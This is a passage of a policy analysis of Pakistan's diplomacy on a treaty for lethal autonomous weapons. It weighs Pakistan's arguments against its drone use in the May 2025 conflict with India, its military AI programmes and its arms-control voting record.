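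The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Midway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference overran by a day and ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate such an instrument. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the parties would keep talking until 2028.

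Observers disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the outcome as an opening towards an international agreement, though it noted that the United States and Russia were reluctant. Andreas Ziegler, a law professor in Lausanne, described only a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). His description seems closer to the facts, because the GGE had already been talking for nine years and the conference gave it no power to do more. But the parties did have an agreed set of elements to work from, which they had lacked in 2021.

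The result shows the weakness of Pakistan's choice of forum. A CCW protocol needs only twenty states to take effect, but the 98 states that wanted a binding instrument could not start negotiating one without consensus. Those 98 are slightly more than half of the UN's 193 members, so supporters could try to open negotiations through the General Assembly and accept that Russia would stay out. It is not clear how Pakistan responded to the outcome in November. If it holds to what it said in October 2025, it will have to wait until at least 2028 for its protocol, and Russia will still be able to block it then.

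## Do Pakistan's interests and conduct fit its words?

Pakistan's interests fit its words fairly well. Its main rival, India, is richer and better armed, so a treaty that limited both countries would probably restrict India more. Pakistan's conduct fits them less well. It sent armed drones into India in May 2025, its air force is developing unmanned aircraft that use AI, and it has not joined treaties that would ban weapons its army uses.

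### The security argument

Pakistan's legal and ethical case for a treaty is mostly about civilians, while its security case is about war between nuclear powers. It set out the security case most fully in a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI. In it, Pakistan argues that nuclear deterrence depends on people perceiving a threat correctly, weighing it rationally and deciding whether to hold back. It says that software that takes over part of this work makes accidental or automatic escalation more likely.

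Much of the danger comes from speed, because when weapons react at "machine speed", commanders have less time to find out what is happening and diplomats have less time to stop it. In October 2025 Pakistan asked the First Committee how an AI-driven command system would react if it detected a high-speed missile. Some missiles in South Asia can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Neither a machine nor a person could tell from a radar track which kind was coming, but a person might wait before responding.

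Pakistan also expects governments to use force more readily if AI seems to offer them efficient attacks and a decisive advantage. Fighting between autonomous conventional weapons could then draw in nuclear forces, especially where conventional and nuclear forces share bases or command systems. AI surveillance might also give a government false confidence that it could destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched. Pakistan has reason to worry about that, because its threat to retaliate is believable only if enough of its warheads would survive a first strike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 170.

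In 2023 Pakistan told the First Committee that if governments failed to address these risks, states "faced with existing asymmetries" would have to defend themselves with the capabilities they had. Pakistan often uses "asymmetries" to refer to India's military advantage. Pakistan seems to be warning that, although it wants limits, it will not hold back while it waits for them.

This argument only partly supports a treaty on LAWS. A program that locates hidden enemy missiles does not attack anything, so a ban on LAWS would not cover it. Pakistan recognises this gap and agrees with critics that the CCW talks have given "insufficient and declining attention" to security. Its 2023 working paper for the Conference on Disarmament proposed a new agenda item on military AI. The 2025 submission suggested measures the Conference might negotiate, including a commitment to keep human judgement in nuclear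 decisions and a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems.

### Limits that would bind India

About a week before the vote on L.77, Pakistani delegate Gul Qaiser complained to the committee that "one state" in South Asia was receiving advanced weapons and sensitive technologies. He clearly meant India, as Arab News' *At UN, Pakistan voices concern over supply of advanced weapons* (2024) noted. In the same speech he asked for a protocol on LAWS and for a "strategic restraint regime" in South Asia, which would include a balance of conventional forces.

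India has shown little interest in a regional bargain. It cast the only vote against Pakistan's 2024 draft on regional arms control, which 179 states supported, according to the UN General Assembly committee report. Pakistan abstained on an Indian draft about reducing nuclear danger. A worldwide protocol may therefore be the only realistic way for Pakistan to get limits on Indian weapons.

The technological gap with India gives Pakistan another reason. Mirza and Mujahid (2025), writing in a Pakistani policy journal, put the cost of Pakistan's national robotics centre at $1.67 million. They also cite a report that India announced $1.2 billion of AI investment in 2024. Neither figure is a military budget, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia* also places Pakistan's military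 AI at an earlier stage than India's, though cooperation with China could narrow the gap.

India and Pakistan already accept limits on mines under the CCW's amended protocol. In 2023 India said that it had stopped producing undetectable mines and made its existing ones detectable, according to the United Nations record. So a CCW protocol can affect the weapons India makes. But that protocol let India keep its mines, and a ban on weapons without human control would be stricter.

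### Drones in the May 2025 fighting

Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India said the attackers were militants backed by Pakistan, which Pakistan denied. India launched airstrikes on 7 May. Indian officials quoted by Daily Sabah said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border at 36 places the next night to probe India's air defences.

The Diplomat (2025) describes a Pakistani attack on 10 May that used Turkish-origin Songar drones and Yiha-III loitering munitions to target airfields, ammunition depots and military cantonments. It seems to count only one Pakistani wave, unlike the Indian account. The sources agree more on the equipment, as India's Press Information Bureau, a government office, listed Yihas among the wreckage Indian forces recovered.

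It is less clear how these drones found their targets. A pilot may have aimed them by video, or a crew may have entered coordinates before launch, and neither method would make them LAWS. The reports from May 2025 contain too little detail to establish whether Pakistan has LAWS.

Pakistan was less cautious about India's weapons. In its 2025 general statement to the First Committee, Pakistan accused India of using "autonomous loitering munitions" and called this the first such use by one nuclear-armed state against another. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* describes the best-known of these munitions, the Israeli-made Harop, as capable of autonomous reconnaissance and precision strikes, but The New Arab reports that it crashes into its target on an operator's command. Both may be right, since a munition can search by itself and then wait for an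 order. Deccan Herald's *Loitering munitions a gamble in the sky*, an Indian commentary, likewise describes such weapons as combining human inputs with sensor data to identify a target.

If an operator ordered each Harop strike, Pakistan's word "autonomous" was an exaggeration. The word fits the older Harpy better, which homes in on radar signals and can attack without an operator's approval. Basrur, an Indian analyst, writes that India used Harpys as well. Pakistan's own draft would prohibit the Harpy under the stricter reading of human control. But if Pakistan calls every loitering munition autonomous, it will have trouble explaining why its Yiha-III is different.

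The fighting gives some support to Pakistan's claim that such weapons make force easier to use. The New Arab quotes the view that India turned to Harops to avoid losing more aircraft or having pilots captured. Without Harops, India might have stopped sooner, or it might have relied more on missiles, which would hardly have been safer. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* concludes that drones and loitering munitions made it harder for both militaries to interpret escalation. This is a problem with unmanned weapons in general, whether a human or a machine picks the target, and Pakistan's drones contributed to it.

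In a statement apparently from October 2016, Pakistan also called for international regulation of the development and use of armed drones, and said that their use violated state sovereignty. In 2025 it sent its own armed drones across the border, and it described its military response to India as self-defence under the UN Charter. The two positions are compatible, because Pakistan had asked for regulation, not abolition. But it acquired armed drones without waiting for the rules, and it may well do the same with autonomous weapons.

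### Military AI at home

Pakistan's air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in August 2020. Its chief said the centre would help bring AI into operations, though the scope of its work was not yet public, according to Quwa's *Pakistan Air Force Delves into Artificial Intelligence Development* (2020). The army followed in 2022 with a centre for emerging technologies. Not all of this work concerns weapons. *South Asia's AI arms race*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International, says the army centre does AI research in cybersecurity.

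On 21 November 2024, between Pakistan's two votes for the LAWS resolution, a senior air force officer said the service was developing AI-based unmanned aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. Siddiqui (2024), in *PAF aims AI-based air mastery in future*, reported the remark from an arms fair in Karachi where Pakistan also launched a new drone, the Shahpar-III. Pakistan's draft treaty would probably allow such an aircraft if the pilot flying beside it made every decision to fire, but might well ban it if it chose and attacked targets on its own.

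Pakistan's armed forces have reasons to want that kind of autonomy. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, says the advantages of LAWS include working when communications fail and needing fewer soldiers on the battlefield. The Press Information Bureau says India jammed Pakistan's air defences in May 2025. A country that expects jamming will be interested in munitions that need no radio link, but Pakistan's own draft would largely rule them out.

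Pakistan has not offered to give up lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) unilaterally. In its 2025 submission, it supports a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse that commitment. On LAWS, it asks for a binding protocol but makes no promise about what it will do in the meantime.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and fissile material

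On 5 November 2024, the day it voted for L.77, Pakistan abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The committee adopted that resolution by 166 votes to 1, with 15 abstentions, including India's. Pakistan had also abstained in 2023, and that year it told a meeting of the treaty's members that its security needs made mines necessary. It said it preferred the CCW protocol, which takes account of the "military utility of landmines". It added that only its military uses mines and that it bans their export.

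Pakistan's record on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, looks similar. It abstained in 2023 on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans them. In 2024 the committee adopted another resolution by 139 votes to 1, with 38 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will lists Pakistan among the states that explained their votes but does not show how it voted. It probably abstained again. States negotiated the bans on mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, so abstaining is consistent with Pakistan's preference for that forum. But Pakistan has said openly that it also wants to keep mines.

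Pakistan took a harder line on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. It voted against the 2024 draft decision on a treaty to end production of this material for weapons. The *Joint Statement by Canada, Germany, and the Netherlands on L.31* (2024) argued that such a treaty would be an important contribution to disarmament. But Pakistan's ambassador Usman Iqbal Jadoon had called a treaty that only stopped future production a "non-starter", according to APP's *Pakistan rejects as ‘flawed’ proposed treaty banning production of fissile material*. He said the states pushing for it had already amassed more fissile material than they needed, and that the treaty would "perpetuate asymmetries".

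Jadoon had a point about stockpiles, since a country with tons of spare material gives up little when it stops production. But Pakistan also has a more direct interest in opposing the treaty, which would stop its own production of fissile material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes that production as growing. In 2025 Pakistan even voted against a paragraph that asked the Conference on Disarmament to bear in mind its own 2009 programme of work, because that programme had centred on negotiating the treaty.

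In the 2025 submission, Pakistan praises the Conference's consensus rule for "safeguarding all states' vital security interests". The same rule protects Russia's interests in the CCW. Pakistan can fairly criticise Russia's reasons for opposing a treaty on LAWS, but it is in a poor position to complain that a single government can stop the talks.

Pakistan does accept some arms control. It belongs to all five CCW protocols and said in October 2025 that it complies with them. It seems willing to accept limits that leave it the weapons it thinks it needs, but it resists agreements that would remove those weapons or make an existing disadvantage permanent.

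### Was the vote cheap?

A sceptic can explain the 2024 vote without supposing that Pakistan wants to give anything up. The resolution imposed no obligations, and 165 other states voted for it. The protocol Pakistan asks for needs consensus, so it may never be adopted. Meanwhile, Pakistan can call for strict rules, buy and build drones, and earn goodwill among developing countries. Many of these countries fear that powerful states will shape the rules on AI to their own advantage, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025). On this view, Pakistan loses nothing by proposing even the strictest clauses, since they are unlikely to become law.

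However, Pakistan did more than join a large majority. It wrote a draft instrument and voted for every contested paragraph of L.77, including some that India opposed. It has asked for binding rules since 2013. Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025) reported that its defence minister took the wider subject of military AI to the Security Council in September 2025. A government that wanted only goodwill could have voted yes and left the drafting to others. But writing a proposal takes diplomats' time and does not restrict the armed forces, so it is better evidence of effort than of willingness to give up weapons.

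A better answer to the sceptic is that a treaty restraining India would make Pakistan safer, so Pakistan has reason to want one whether or not it cares about the ethics. But self-interest could also limit its support. If India refused to join a protocol, Pakistan would have to decide whether to bind itself alone. Like India, it has chosen to stay outside the ban on mines. Its support could also weaken if its air force acquired aircraft that picked their own targets. It might then prefer a loose definition of human control, which it has so far left undefined. Pakistan probably wants a treaty that binds both countries, but there is little sign that it would accept one that bound only itself.
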